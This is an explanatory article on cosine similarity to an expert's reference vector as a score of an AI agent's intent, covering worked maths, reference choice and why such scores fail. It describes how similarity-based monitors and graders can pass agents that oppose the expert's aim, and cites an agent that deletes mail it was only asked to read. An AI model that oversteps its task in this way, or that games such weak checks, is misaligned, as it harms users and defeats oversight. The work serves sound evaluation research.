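# Cosine similarity to an expert's reference vector as a measure of an AI agent's intent

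## How the score is computed and what it is taken to show

Developers use cosine similarity to a reference vector to estimate how closely an AI system's aim matches that of a trusted person or system. Software converts the AI system's output, usually text, into a list of numbers called a vector, does the same with the corresponding material from the expert, and computes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Developers use the score to grade answers, to detect a system that has strayed from its task, and as part of the reward in training. The computation compares only the two vectors, so it measures intent only to the extent that they contain information about it.

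An agent is an AI system that chooses a series of actions to reach a goal. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that run on a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text. Each action depends on the goal and everything that has happened so far, and the environment returns feedback before the next one. The expert is the person or trusted system whose plan, demonstration or preferences serve as the standard. Intent is the outcome an agent or expert is trying to bring about, as distinct from the words or single action used. *I See What You Want* (Jia, Qu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the distinction with remote-controlled robots. An operator who steers a gripper towards an apple may mean to put it in a basket or hand it to someone, and an observer cannot tell which from the grasp alone.

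An encoder is a trained model that turns text, images or behaviour into a vector called an embedding, an ordered list of numbers that is often several hundred long. CLIP, a widely used encoder for images and captions, was trained on pairs collected from the internet. Training raised the similarity between each image and its own caption and lowered it for mismatched pairs. Engineers do not assign meanings to individual positions in the list. The reference vector stands for the expert's intent. In the simplest case, it is the embedding of one answer or plan that the expert wrote.

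### The cosine, worked by hand

For an agent's vector a and a reference vector r, the formula is

cos(a, r) = (a · r) / (‖a‖ × ‖r‖)

The numerator is the dot product, the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. The denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths, where a length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

If a = (2, 1, 2) and r = (1, 2, 2), the dot product is 2×1 + 1×2 + 2×2 = 8. The length of a is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, and the length of r is √(1 + 4 + 4), also 3. The cosine is therefore 8/9, or about 0.889, an angle of roughly 27 degrees.

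Doubling every entry of a gives (4, 2, 4). The dot product rises to 16 and the length of a to 6, so the cosine is still 16/18, or 0.889. Any positive multiplier appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so the cosine depends only on direction. Many programs first divide each vector by its length. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how agents learn long tasks, notes that the cosine then equals the dot product.

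A cosine of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction. A cosine of 0 means they are at right angles, as r is to (2, -1, 0), and -1 means they point in opposite directions, as r and (-1, -2, -2) do. IBM's *What is cosine similarity?* describes vectors at right angles as "unrelated" and opposite vectors as "dissimilar". These labels fit geometric vectors better than they fit sentences. According to Arize's *Embedding distance*, a documentation page for a tool that evaluates model outputs, OpenAI's text-embedding-3 models in practice give no negative values for pairs of natural-language texts. With these models, a sentence and its direct contradiction therefore do not score -1, and the negative half of the scale goes unused.

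### From a cosine to an intent score

In its general form, the score that developers report or feed into training is

s = clip(g × cos(a, r), 0, 1)

Here s is the intent score and g is the gain, a constant multiplying the cosine. The clip sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. The worked example scores 0.889 with a gain of 1. With a gain of 1.25, the product is 1.11, which the clip reduces to 1, the same score a perfect match would get. The software often then applies a threshold to turn the continuous score into accept or reject.

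No published standard appears to define a score of exactly this form. Its parts occur separately, in systems whose developers have documented them.

The most similar method comes from robotics. In *JoyInside-VLM-Agent*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) train an agent for robots and smart toys that keeps a queue of planned tasks. A second model rewrites the queue as an ordinary sentence, which the developers call the reconstructed intent. An encoder embeds this sentence and the user's original request, which replaces the expert's reference, and the cosine between them enters the agent's reward. The general form clips negative cosines to 0, but this system rescales the whole range from -1 to 1 evenly onto 0 to 1. The worked example would score 0.944 instead of 0.889. The difference is larger for an unrelated plan, whose vector is at a right angle to the request's and which would score 0.5 instead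 of 0.

*IntentScore* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses a gain to choose among mouse clicks and keystrokes proposed by an agent that operates a computer. The tool embeds the current state of the screen and task, and separately embeds each proposed action together with the agent's stated reason for it. It divides the cosine between the two embeddings by a temperature learned in training, which is equivalent to multiplying by a gain of one over the temperature, and does not clip the result. The agent takes the highest-scoring action if its score exceeds 0.10 and otherwise uses its default choice. Klissarov and colleagues describe a method by Du and colleagues that does cut off the lower end, giving zero reward for similarities below a chosen threshold and leaving those above it unchanged.

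Some scores use more than one reference. *Nautilus Compass* (2026), a monitor for coding agents, compares each user prompt with short texts that describe wanted and unwanted behaviour. It aggregates the similarities for each group of texts, subtracts one aggregate from the other, and labels the result "aligned", "neutral" or "deviation".

### What the vectors stand for

The formula accepts any two vectors of the same length. What counts as intent changes with the material behind them.

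For written plans and answers, intent means the outcome that the text describes. *Multi-Agent Planning Using Visual Language Models* (2024) scores a household plan against a correct one by computing cosines between their sentences, averaging the best matches, and combining that average with a separate score for matching verbs and nouns. Because a sentence's best match can come from anywhere in the other plan, the score allows for differences in the wording and order of steps.

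When the score is computed from recorded behaviour, the agent's intent is taken to be the outcome that the recording appears to show or approach. Klissarov and colleagues describe a system for the game Minecraft that embeds the last 16 frames of play and a written goal, such as shearing a sheep, and uses the similarity between the two embeddings as the agent's reward. Human evaluators can apply a stricter standard. Under the scoring guideline in *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge computer-using agents, they check whether every action serves the user's true intent, so an agent that finishes its task but deletes mail it was only asked to read gets 0 for intent alignment. A similarity score between the final screen and the instruction could easily miss the deletion.

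Activations are the internal vectors that a neural network computes while it processes an input. A researcher can record an agent's activations while it works and compare them with a direction derived from examples of the behaviour the expert wants. Intent here means an internal pattern that accompanies the pursuit of a goal. An advantage of this method is that the agent does not have to report anything, but the researcher has to show that the chosen direction is related to the goal.

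The weights of a reward function are the most explicit of the four. A reward function assigns a number to each outcome. A simple one multiplies each feature of the outcome by a weight and adds up the results, so intent here means a set of trade-offs. Suppose the worked vectors hold a delivery robot's weights for speed, care and low energy use. The agent's (2, 1, 2) puts twice as much weight on speed as on care, while the expert's (1, 2, 2) does the reverse, yet the cosine is still 0.889. Cosine similarity also ignores the vectors' length, but this is easy to defend here because doubling every weight leaves the robot's ranking of outcomes unchanged. Embeddings have no comparable guarantee, and their positions have no agreed meanings that a reader could inspect.

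### A yellow sky that passes

LlamaIndex, a software toolkit for building applications on LLMs, includes an *Embedding Similarity Evaluator* that embeds a generated answer and a reference answer and reports their similarity, without using the question. In an example from the documentation, the evaluator gives the wrong answer "The sky is yellow." a score of about 0.918 against the reference "The sky is blue." and marks it as passing. The example sets the threshold at 0.6, but this score would also clear the default of 0.8.

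Two other runs on the same page use the default encoder and threshold. Against a paragraph explaining why the sky is often blue, the short correct answer "The sky is typically blue" scores 0.875 and passes. A reply that apologises for not having enough context to answer scores 0.722 and fails, so the score separates the answer from the refusal. The false statement scores higher than the true one, but this is not a controlled comparison because the runs differ in encoder and reference length.

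LlamaIndex tells its users that a high score does not guarantee a correct answer, and that embedding similarity mainly captures "relevancy". The two sentences that scored 0.918 are both about the sky and its colour, so the score is reasonable if it is used to check whether an answer is on topic. But it is a false positive if it is used to check agreement with the expert, because the agent gets a high score without doing what the expert intends.

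One false positive shows that an error is possible, but not how common it is. A common summary over many cases is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose three agents that follow the expert's intent score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two that don't score 0.85 and 0.5. The agent that follows the intent scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank negative cases above positive ones. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but the number of false positives does. With a cut-off of 0.8, the agent that scores 0.85 without following the intent passes. With a cut-off of 0.88 it fails, but so do two of the three agents that follow the intent.

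### From the number back to the intent

Interpreting a score of 0.918 as "this agent intends nearly what the expert intends" requires four assumptions, any of which can be false while the others are true: the text accurately describes the intent, the vector preserves that information, the angle between the vectors measures how similar the intents are, and a given score indicates the same degree of similarity in every case.

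A text can leave out the part of the intent that matters, or it can differ from what the agent goes on to do. The task queues in *JoyInside-VLM-Agent* contain coarse action labels without objects or details, so a queue that amounts to "fetch, then deliver" fits a request for medicine even if the agent is about to fetch the wrong bottle. Li and colleagues therefore describe a queue's score as a measure of whether the plan covers the right types of task, not whether the details are correct or the task is completed. They also call embedding similarity an imperfect proxy for task success.

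Even a complete and honest text passes through an encoder that records much else besides. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, write about measurement in social science, where researchers use the same cosine to measure novelty or bias. They split an embedding into a part c that carries the property of interest and a part z that carries nuisance content such as topic, style and length. For two texts the cosine becomes

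cos = (c₁ · c₂ + z₁ · z₂) / (√(‖c₁‖² + ‖z₁‖²) × √(‖c₂‖² + ‖z₂‖²))

If the intent parts have length 1 and point in opposite directions, and the nuisance parts are identical with length 5, the cosine similarity is (-1 + 25)/26, or about 0.923. Opposite intents on the same topic can therefore score about as high as the yellow sky did. A real encoder may not separate the two parts this cleanly, but the calculation shows how little the intent part may contribute to the score.

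Even if an encoder isolated intent perfectly, the choice of cosine would still need a justification. Li and colleagues point out that theory does not provide one, and that another function of the same vectors, such as the straight-line distance between their tips, might track the property better. The two can disagree. In the worked example, doubling a leaves the cosine at 0.889 but moves the tip of a from 1.4 to 3.6 units away from the tip of r. Researchers can determine which function behaves like a measure of intent only with evidence about agents whose intent they already know.

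The last inference is that scores are comparable across cases. Developers tend to make it without noticing when they copy a threshold from one project to another. Jia and colleagues asked several models to describe what a robot's operator was doing, then scored the same descriptions against reference labels with two encoders. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 0.581 under Sentence-BERT, an encoder for sentences, and 0.741 under SigLIP, an encoder trained on images with text. Luna's average would therefore fail a threshold of 0.7 under Sentence-BERT and pass it under SigLIP. The researchers' own model scored 0.825 and 0.879, so changing the encoder shrinks its lead over Luna from 0.244 to 0.138, although the order stays the same. Developers also use different thresholds. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) reports values from 0.30 to 0.95 in nine cosine checks found in the code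 of agent software.

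## Choosing the vector that stands for the expert's intent

A developer has to choose the reference vector before scoring any agent. It can come from one expert text, from several, or from a contrast between what the expert wants and what they want to avoid. The same agent can pass with one reference and fail with another, even if the encoder and threshold stay the same.

### One text or demonstration

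For a single expert text t, the reference is just its embedding:

r = e(t)

The material doesn't have to be text. *RoboCLIP* (2023), a method for training robots, uses a video of one expert demonstration.

When there is only one reference, its form matters a great deal. Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, using a simulated kitchen where a robot arm opens doors and turns knobs. They ranked camera frames from successful and failed attempts by their similarity to a goal, then measured the share of the top 25 frames that showed the goal achieved. With CLIP as the encoder and the same intended outcomes throughout, the share was 90.8% for goal images from the same kitchen, 60.7% for images from the internet, 41.9% for drawings and 9.8% for written goals. Picking frames at random would be expected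 to give 11.4%. Cosine similarity may be part of the problem with written goals, since straight-line distance worked better for them in a separate comparison.

### The average of several

A developer who has several expert texts can average their embeddings:

r = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

Averaging the vectors makes sense when the texts describe the same outcome in different words, because accidental differences partly cancel. Cui and colleagues instead averaged the cosines to several goal images, and using more images generally improved the results. If the reference vectors have length 1, the two methods rank agents identically, because the average cosine equals the cosine to the average vector multiplied by the average vector's length, which is the same for every agent.

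Averaging expert plans works badly when the plans are valid but different. Suppose an expert would accept either a taxi or a train to get a visitor from the airport to the office. Let the taxi plan be (1, 0) and the train plan (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.707. The cosine between the taxi plan and the average is 0.5 / (1 × 0.707), or 0.707, and the train plan gets the same score. An agent that books and pays for both on the same trip might have the vector (1, 1), which points in the same direction as the average and scores 1. A threshold of 0.8 would therefore reject both expert plans and accept the double booking.

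Assuming right angles exaggerates the loss, because two plans for the same trip share a topic and their embeddings would normally be closer together. If two embeddings of length 1 have a cosine of c with each other, each has a cosine of √((1 + c)/2) with their average, which is 0.894 for c = 0.6. The loss grows with the number of different plans. Four plans whose embeddings are at right angles to one another would each have a cosine of only 0.5 with their average.

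The published examples come from recommendation and search rather than expert plans, but the geometry is the same. In *PinnerSage* (2020), a paper on the recommendation system of the image-sharing site Pinterest, Pal, Eksombatchai and colleagues merged the embeddings of three images, one each about painting, shoes and science fiction. The concept that best matched the result was "energy boosting breakfast". In an example from the *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026), a user watched videos about vehicles and about cooking. An averaged vector had a cosine of 0.199 with the next video the user responded to, while the closest of several separate vectors had 0.942. These are single illustrations, but *Beyond Single Embeddings* (2025) reports a systematic test on synthetic data with several correct targets per query. Models that produced one query vector learned roughly the average of the targets and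 never scored above 20%, while a model that produced several vectors found every target.

Pal and colleagues avoid the average by using a medoid, the member of a group with the smallest sum of squared distances to the other members:

r = rₘ, where m minimises Σⱼ ‖rₘ − rⱼ‖²

A medoid is always something an expert wrote, so it cannot be about breakfast. But it represents only one plan. In the taxi and train example, the two sums are equal, and whichever plan the software picks, the other scores 0.

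### The best match among several

Keeping the references separate and taking the highest cosine solves the travel problem:

s = max(cos(a, r₁), cos(a, r₂), …, cos(a, rₙ))

*Synergizing Implicit and Explicit User Interests* (2025) describes a later Pinterest system that scores items against several user vectors in this way. For the trip from the airport, changing the formula reverses the ranking.

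| Agent's plan | Taxi text only | Average of both | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (1, 0) | 1 | 0.707 | 1 |
| Train (0, 1) | 0 | 0.707 | 1 |
| Both at once (1, 1) | 0.707 | 1 | 0.707 |

Pal and colleagues measured how much the best match can help by counting how often a vector representing a user had a cosine above 0.8 with the next image the user chose. Compared with using the user's last image, an average weighted towards recent images improved the result by 25%, and the closest of three group averages improved it by 98%. The software picked the closest group after seeing the next image, so 98% is an upper limit. A best-match intent score likewise selects the reference after seeing the agent's plan. This is fair if every reference is acceptable on its own, but each extra reference gives a wrong plan another chance to match, and one carelessly written reference can let many agents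 pass.

### Desired minus undesired

A developer can also write down what the expert doesn't want and subtract:

s = cos(a, r⁺) − cos(a, r⁻)

One way to score an agent is to take its cosine with r⁺, the embedding of the desired description, and subtract its cosine with r⁻, the embedding of the undesired one. If r⁺ and r⁻ have length 1, this score ranks agents in the same order as their cosine with the difference vector r⁺ − r⁻. Researchers who build directions from activations often subtract vectors in the same way.

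Subtracting one description's vector from the other removes what the two have in common. Let "open the microwave" be (5, 1) and "close the microwave" be (5, -1), where the first entry represents the topic and the second the intent. Their cosine is 0.923, as in the earlier example of opposite intents on the same topic. Subtracting the second vector from the first gives (0, 2), which has no topic component.

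The agent's side can be a difference too. Adeniji, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning*, tested a reward that compares a change in the scene with a change in the text:

reward = (F(sᵢ) − F(s₀)) · (L(x) − L(x₀))

F embeds images and L embeds text. The image sᵢ shows the current scene, s₀ shows the starting scene, x is the instruction, and x₀ is its opposite. The reference is therefore a direction of change from a starting state. *CLIP feature-based randomized control using images and text* (2024) describes a robot controller based on a similar idea. The controller chooses movements that make the latest change in the image more similar to the instruction than to its opposite.

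Adeniji and colleagues use a dot product as the reward, which can track progress that a cosine misses. If the vector is (5, -1) for a closed microwave, (5, 0) for a half-open one and (5, 1) for an open one, then opening the door halfway changes the vector by (0, 1) and opening it fully changes it by (0, 2). The dot products of these changes with the text difference (0, 2) are 2 and 4, so the reward rises as the door opens. The cosine is 1 in both cases because it ignores the size of the change, and it is undefined at the start, when nothing has changed. Still, Cui and colleagues, who introduced the underlying method, found that the cosine between differences worked best for goals given as images.

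Adeniji and colleagues used such rewards only for early training and then trained the robot on a hand-written task reward, partly because the early rewards were noisy. When they plotted this score and two others along a successful expert run, none rose smoothly. The method also needs a suitable opposite, which exists for "open the microwave" but not for "summarise the report". If the undesired text is much longer than the desired one, the difference between their vectors will partly encode length.

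*RoboCLIP* edited a reference vector by taking the embedding of a video in which a robot pushes a button, subtracting the embedding of the words "red button" and adding that of "green drawer". A robot trained with the edited vector did better on the drawer task than one trained with a text reference alone, before any further training on the task itself.

### Rewriting the references in Nautilus Compass

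*Nautilus Compass* documents a case in which rewriting the references improved the result more than replacing the encoder did. The monitor calls its references anchors. It began with 25 descriptions of wanted behaviour and 25 of unwanted behaviour. For a user prompt q, and with equal weights on the anchors, the current version computes

drift(q) = mean of the 3 highest cosines with wanted anchors − mean of the 3 highest cosines with unwanted anchors

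The developer arrived at it in four steps and tested each on the same 100 prompts.

| Version | AUROC | Accuracy at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Maxims, averaged | 0.5056 | 55% |
| Anchors rewritten as tasks | 0.7928 | 74% |
| Mean of the top three instead of the average | 0.7935 | 74% |
| Multilingual encoder instead of a mainly Chinese one | 0.8352 | 77% |
| Ten more unwanted anchors | 0.9232 | 84% |

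The original anchors, maxims such as "simplicity over cleverness", separated wanted from unwanted prompts no better than guessing. The developer replaced them with first-person sentences about concrete actions, such as checking a new release by requesting its live web address. According to the developer, the maxims failed because their grammatical form differs from that of the questions and commands users write, which lowers their cosine similarity to wanted and unwanted prompts alike.

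Low cosines alone would not produce an AUROC near 0.5. In the microwave example, suppose the reference keeps its intent but its nuisance part, the entry of 5, is at a right angle to that of the prompts. The cosines for the same intent and the opposite intent fall from 1 and 0.923 to 0.038 and -0.038. The gap is still 0.077, and the ranking is unchanged. The ranking fails when differences in wording between prompts change the cosine more than the intent does. A maxim makes this more likely because it contains no action that the encoder could match.

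Besides changing the grammar, the rewriting made the anchors more concrete and added more of the vocabulary that programmers use. A baseline that used generic keywords as anchors reached 0.7484 on the same test, even though keywords, like the maxims, don't resemble the prompts grammatically. This baseline had the advantage of the multilingual encoder, so the two scores aren't directly comparable, but the result suggests that sentence form explains only part of the gain.

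Replacing the average with the top three hardly changed the AUROC, but it lets users see which anchors caused an alert. The last step is the least trustworthy. The developer found that the monitor had classified 23 of the 50 unwanted prompts as wanted, rephrased ten such examples as new unwanted anchors, and ran the test again on the same prompts. As the developer acknowledges, the final 0.9232 therefore partly measures how well the anchors fit prompts that had already been used to revise them.

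The test set is also small, with 50 wanted and 50 unwanted prompts. The developer wrote them all and used them to choose the monitor's thresholds. A random score obtained 0.4408 on this set instead of the expected 0.5, which shows roughly how far chance can move the result. The paper's abstract and the *Nautilus Compass* project page give an AUROC of 0.83 for prompts from real sessions that another model labelled, but in the paper's section on this test, the developer promises to report the results later.

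The monitor scores the user's prompt, not what the agent does next. When the developer showed the monitor's alerts to six language models, the models' average rating for refusing to invent earlier agreements rose from 0.800 to 0.871, but the overall change in behaviour was not statistically significant.

### When the user changes the goal

Even a well-written reference can go out of date. Suppose a user asks for a program in Python and later decides on Java. If the reference is still the embedding of the first request, an agent that ignores the correction scores higher than one that follows it. With the microwave vectors, an agent that follows a withdrawn instruction to open the door would score 1, and one that follows the new instruction to close it would score 0.923.

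Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, built a benchmark called IntentFlux to measure how well agents cope with such changes. They represent the user's intent as a set of goals, and a simulated user adds, deletes and replaces goals during the conversation. Early on, the user gives some plausible values that they later replace and some constraints that they later withdraw. The researchers kept a withdrawn constraint only if obeying it would change the grade. At the end, the simulated user asks for an answer without repeating the current goals.

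The benchmark grades task outcomes and does not use cosine similarity. Its tasks include programming, mathematics, database queries and summaries, and each keeps its original grader, which might run the code or check the final number. Eight models each answered between 57.6% and 64.0% of the 125 tasks fully correctly when they got the final request in a single message, and between 18.4% and 26.4% in the hardest conversations.

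Conversation length does not explain most of the drop in score. When Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-122B, it averaged 0.778 on a single message, 0.734 on conversations without revisions, and 0.469 on conversations with the same number of turns but with revisions. School mathematics was an exception, where the model scored 0.667 with or without revisions.

A developer who wants to keep the reference vector current has to work out which goals still stand, just as the agent does. Embedding the whole conversation would mix withdrawn goals with current ones. A second model could track the current goals and rewrite the reference, but its mistakes would affect the similarity score. When Zhang and colleagues gave the agent such a tracker, its average task score rose from 0.367 to 0.467. Giving it the correct list of goals raised the score to 0.549. In a separate run, the agent averaged 0.156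 with a tracker of 2 billion parameters and 0.428 with one of 122 billion. A plain recap of the conversation worked about as well as the larger tracker, so the researchers could not show that the explicit list caused the improvement.

Asking the user to restate the request may be safer. In 100 interactive tasks, the agent averaged 0.720 when the simulated user restated the final goals and 0.594 when it did not. The higher score is about the same as the 0.697 the agent achieved when the goals never changed. A restatement would also give the developer an up-to-date text to embed.

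### Different routes and disagreeing experts

An agent can score low because it has the same aim as the expert but uses a different method. If the taxi text is the only reference, the train plan scores 0, although the visitor reaches the office either way. A developer can check for this problem by scoring the experts' plans against each other. If two plans that the experts accept have a cosine of 0.6, a threshold of 0.7 would reject either plan when the other is the reference.

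The score depends less on the agent's method if the reference vector describes only the outcome. Cui and colleagues use goal images that show an open microwave, not the movements that open it, so any way of opening the door can match. They point out that this works only for goals that visibly change the scene. Describing only the outcome also ignores the method when the expert cares about it, as in the earlier case of the deleted mail.

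Experts may also want different outcomes. Suppose three experts choose the taxi because the visitor must arrive quickly and one chooses the train because it pollutes less. The average of their vectors is (0.75, 0.25). The taxi plan scores 0.949 and the train plan 0.316, but these scores mainly reflect how many experts of each kind the developer recruited. If each plan is scored against the expert vector it matches best, both plans score 1, so an agent passes if it satisfies any one expert. That may be acceptable for travel, but not when one expert wants to delete a customer's records and another wants to keep them.

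Neither formula shows whether two plans differ only in method or also in aim. The experts have to decide that before the developer combines their texts, for instance by judging how similar the plans are. If the aims differ, the developer can keep a separate set of references for each aim and report the scores separately.

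## Why a small angle need not mean a shared intent

Even with a good reference vector, a high cosine can have causes other than shared intent. The vectors may reflect topic and style more than intent. Training can also place unrelated texts close together or make the angles between vectors partly arbitrary.

### Intent and nuisance in one vector

Li and colleagues derive the formula that gave 0.923 for opposite intents on the same topic by imagining an ideal encoder that keeps the intent part c and the nuisance part z in separate entries. An embedding is then e = (c, z), the dot product of two embeddings is c₁ · c₂ + z₁ · z₂, and the squared length of each is ‖c‖² + ‖z‖². Dividing the dot product by the product of the two lengths gives the formula.

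If the two texts have intent parts of equal length and nuisance parts of equal length, the cosine is a weighted average:

cos(e₁, e₂) = w × cos(c₁, c₂) + (1 − w) × cos(z₁, z₂), with w = ‖c‖² / (‖c‖² + ‖z‖²)

Because the weight uses squared lengths, a nuisance part three times as long as the intent part counts nine times as much. With lengths 1 and 3, w is 0.1. Suppose one agent wants the opposite of what the expert wants but has identical nuisance content. Its score is 0.1 × (-1) + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8. Another agent wants what the expert wants but writes differently, so its nuisance part has a cosine of 0.6 with the expert's. Its score is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64. A threshold of 0.7 would accept the agent that opposes the expert and reject the one that agrees. The agreeing agent would need a nuisance cosine above 0.778 to score higher than the opposing one.

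Straight-line distance also wrongly ranks the opposing agent as closer to the expert here. The squared distance to the expert's vector is 4 for the opposing agent and 7.2 for the agreeing one.

The balance between the two parts depends on the encoder and the texts. Li and colleagues measured it indirectly, for gratitude instead of intent. They used sentence embeddings to estimate the probability that a comment expresses gratitude, then tested how well nuisance features predict this estimate. Length and style explained about 2% of its variation, while topic features derived from word counts explained about 78%. The topic figure is probably inflated, because "thanks" counts as a topic word and is also the usual sign of gratitude. Adding the embedding-based estimate to the nuisance features raised AUROC from 0.966 to 0.983, so the embeddings did contain information that the nuisance features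 lacked.

*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) studies preferences, which are closer to intent. On online deliberation platforms, where people vote on statements written by others, participants were more likely to approve statements whose embeddings had a high cosine with those of their own statements. The paper suggests that the encoders may capture preferences, or may capture only similarity of meaning, which correlates with similar preferences on these platforms. If the second explanation is right, an intent score based on cosine similarity would fail wherever that correlation is weak. It is probably weak for agents, because an agent that answers a request usually writes about the topic of the request whether or not it pursues the user's goal.

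### Why unlabelled training cannot isolate intent

A developer who knew which part of the vector held the intent could compute the cosine from that part alone. Li and colleagues argue that training on unlabelled text cannot identify it. Their proof starts with hidden factors h = (c, z), where c is now a single number, and a generator G that turns them into a text. It then goes as follows:

1. Assume that the factors are independent and that each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Plotted as points, the possible values of h form a round cloud.
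2. Rotate the cloud to get h′ = Rh. Because the cloud is round, h′ has the same distribution as h.
3. Define a second generator, G′, that undoes the rotation and then applies G. It produces G′(h′) = G(h), which is the same text.
4. Both generators produce every text with the same probability. If training only rewards a model for giving observed texts a high probability, it has no reason to prefer one over the other.

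If a 45-degree rotation mixes one intent factor, c, with one nuisance factor, z, the first entry of h′ can be (c + z)/√2. A developer who took this entry for the intent would be reading an equal mixture of both.

The assumptions limit what the proof shows. If the factors followed another distribution, the rotation could be detectable, although other kinds of mixing might not be. The condition on training matters more because developers usually train sentence encoders on pairs of texts that should end up close together, and CLIP on images paired with captions. These pairs contain information about what counts as similar, so the proof doesn't apply directly to these encoders. But training on pairs chosen because two sentences are paraphrases, or because a caption fits an image, does little to make the encoder separate intent from topic. Li and colleagues suggest training on pairs that share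 the property of interest and differ in everything else.

The proof also has limited bearing on cosine similarity. Rotating two vectors together doesn't change the angle between them, so the cosine of the full vectors is the same whichever version training finds. But the ambiguity does prevent a developer from later picking out the part of a vector that represents intent.

Li and colleagues don't expect larger models to solve this problem, because a perfect encoder would preserve all the information in a text, including content unrelated to intent. Their objection to relying on scale alone is reasonable, but they don't test whether intent's share of the vector grows with model size.

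### A direction that every text shares

Anisotropy is the tendency of embeddings to share a common direction instead of spreading evenly through the space. Suppose every embedding is the sum of the same component m, of length 2, and an individual part u, of length 1, at right angles to m. In a space with many dimensions, two independent directions are almost at right angles. With 768 entries, a common size for an embedding, their cosine typically differs from 0 by only about 0.04. Two unrelated texts therefore score

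cos = (‖m‖² + u₁ · u₂) / (‖m‖² + 1) ≈ (4 + 0) / 5 = 0.8

In this simple case, the score equals 0.8 + 0.2 × cos(u₁, u₂), where u₁ and u₂ are the individual parts of the two texts. Texts with identical individual parts score 1 and texts with opposite ones score 0.6, so the scale shrinks from between -1 and 1 to between 0.6 and 1. The shared component makes thresholds misleading, but in this case it doesn't change how pairs of texts rank. A shared component could also be why the OpenAI encoders mentioned earlier give no negative values for pairs of texts.

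Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, found much the same pattern in six real encoders, using 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, with ratings rescaled to 0–1. The encoders ranked the pairs about equally well. Their Spearman correlations with the human ratings, which measure agreement in order and equal 1 when two orders are identical, ranged from 0.813 to 0.864. But their cosine values differed widely. People rated 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or higher, while the cosine reached 0.8 for 17.5% of pairs with one encoder and 84.5% with another. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 under one encoder and 0.189 under another.

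Tacheny then fitted an increasing function for each encoder to translate its cosines into human ratings. Among pairs accepted at a threshold of 0.8, the share that people also rated at least 0.8 ranged from 29.0% to 73.4% before the translation and from 78.9% to 85.9% after it. An increasing function can't reverse the order of two scores, so the opposing agent at 0.8 would still rank above the agreeing agent at 0.64.

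### When a few directions dominate

Cosine similarity ranks texts less reliably when their vectors vary much more along a few directions than along the others. Suppose the reference is (20, 3, 1, 2), where the first entry is large for reasons unrelated to meaning. The vector (10, 3, 1, 2) matches it in every other entry and has a cosine of 0.985 with it. The vector (20, 1, 3, 2) has the same first entry but a different pattern in the rest, yet its cosine is higher, at 0.990. A rank-based measure replaces each entry with its rank by size and correlates the ranks. It gives the matching pattern 1 and the different pattern 0.2, because it ignores how much larger the first entry is than the others.

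In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) tested when this matters by comparing 19 similarity measures on 19 encoders and seven datasets of sentence pairs. The datasets covered similarity, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another. Parupudi called an encoder crowded if a single entry of its vectors held more than 1% of the total variance. In a few of the encoders, crowding in this sense did not coincide with a high cosine between random texts.

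| Encoder | Variance in the largest entry | Mean cosine of random pairs | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 41.1% | 0.996 | Crowded |
| Mistral-7B | 3.2% | 0.466 | Crowded |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 2.6% | 0.406 | Crowded |
| all-mpnet-base | 0.3% | 0.016 | Well spread |
| E5-large | 0.2% | 0.696 | Well spread |

Random pairs of embeddings have a higher cosine in E5-large than in Mistral-7B, but E5-large is still in the well-spread group. Its embeddings share a direction, but no single entry dominates the differences between them.

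On the ten well-spread encoders, the cosine had an average Spearman correlation of 0.602 with the correct labels, and the best alternative added only 0.001. On the nine crowded encoders, the cosine averaged 0.324, the best alternative added 0.055, and the rank-based measure alone added 0.053. The share of variance in the largest entry had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the gain and a linear correlation of 0.95, or 0.91 without GPT-2, an extreme case.

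Parupudi also removed the ten directions with the most variance from each encoder's embeddings. On the crowded encoders, this raised the cosine's average from 0.324 to 0.417 and cut the advantage of the alternatives by 87%. Removing ten random directions cut that advantage by only 10%. These results support the view that dominant directions cause the problem, although removing a direction also removes any useful information it contains. On the well-spread encoders, removing the top ten directions lowered the cosine's average by 0.014.

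Eight of the nine crowded encoders are general language models that had no extra training for comparing sentences, so the finding matters most to researchers who compare a language model's activations. With a well-spread sentence encoder, replacing the cosine with another measure barely helps, even on pairs where the cosine does badly. On these encoders, the cosine had an average correlation of 0.593 with the labels for duplicate questions, but 0.236 on PAWS, a dataset that scrambles words to produce misleadingly similar sentences. The best alternative improved neither figure. This is what we would expect from the nuisance formula, since two sentences with nearly the same words share most of their nuisance content.

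### Coordinates without a fixed scale

In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024), Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus identify another problem, which arises when training does not fix the scale of each coordinate. They study recommendation models that give every user and item a vector and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors.

Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, -1), whose cosine is 0. For a user with the vector (3, 1), the model predicts interest of 4 in one film and 2 in the other. Now triple the first coordinate of every film and divide the first coordinate of every user by three. The films become (3, 1) and (3, -1), and the user becomes (1, 1). The predictions are still 4 and 2, but the cosine between the films is

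(3 × 3 + 1 × (-1)) / (√10 × √10) = 8/10 = 0.8

Tripling the films' second coordinate instead, and dividing the users' second coordinate by three, would give a cosine similarity of -0.8. All three versions fit the data equally well, so we can't tell from the data how similar the films are.

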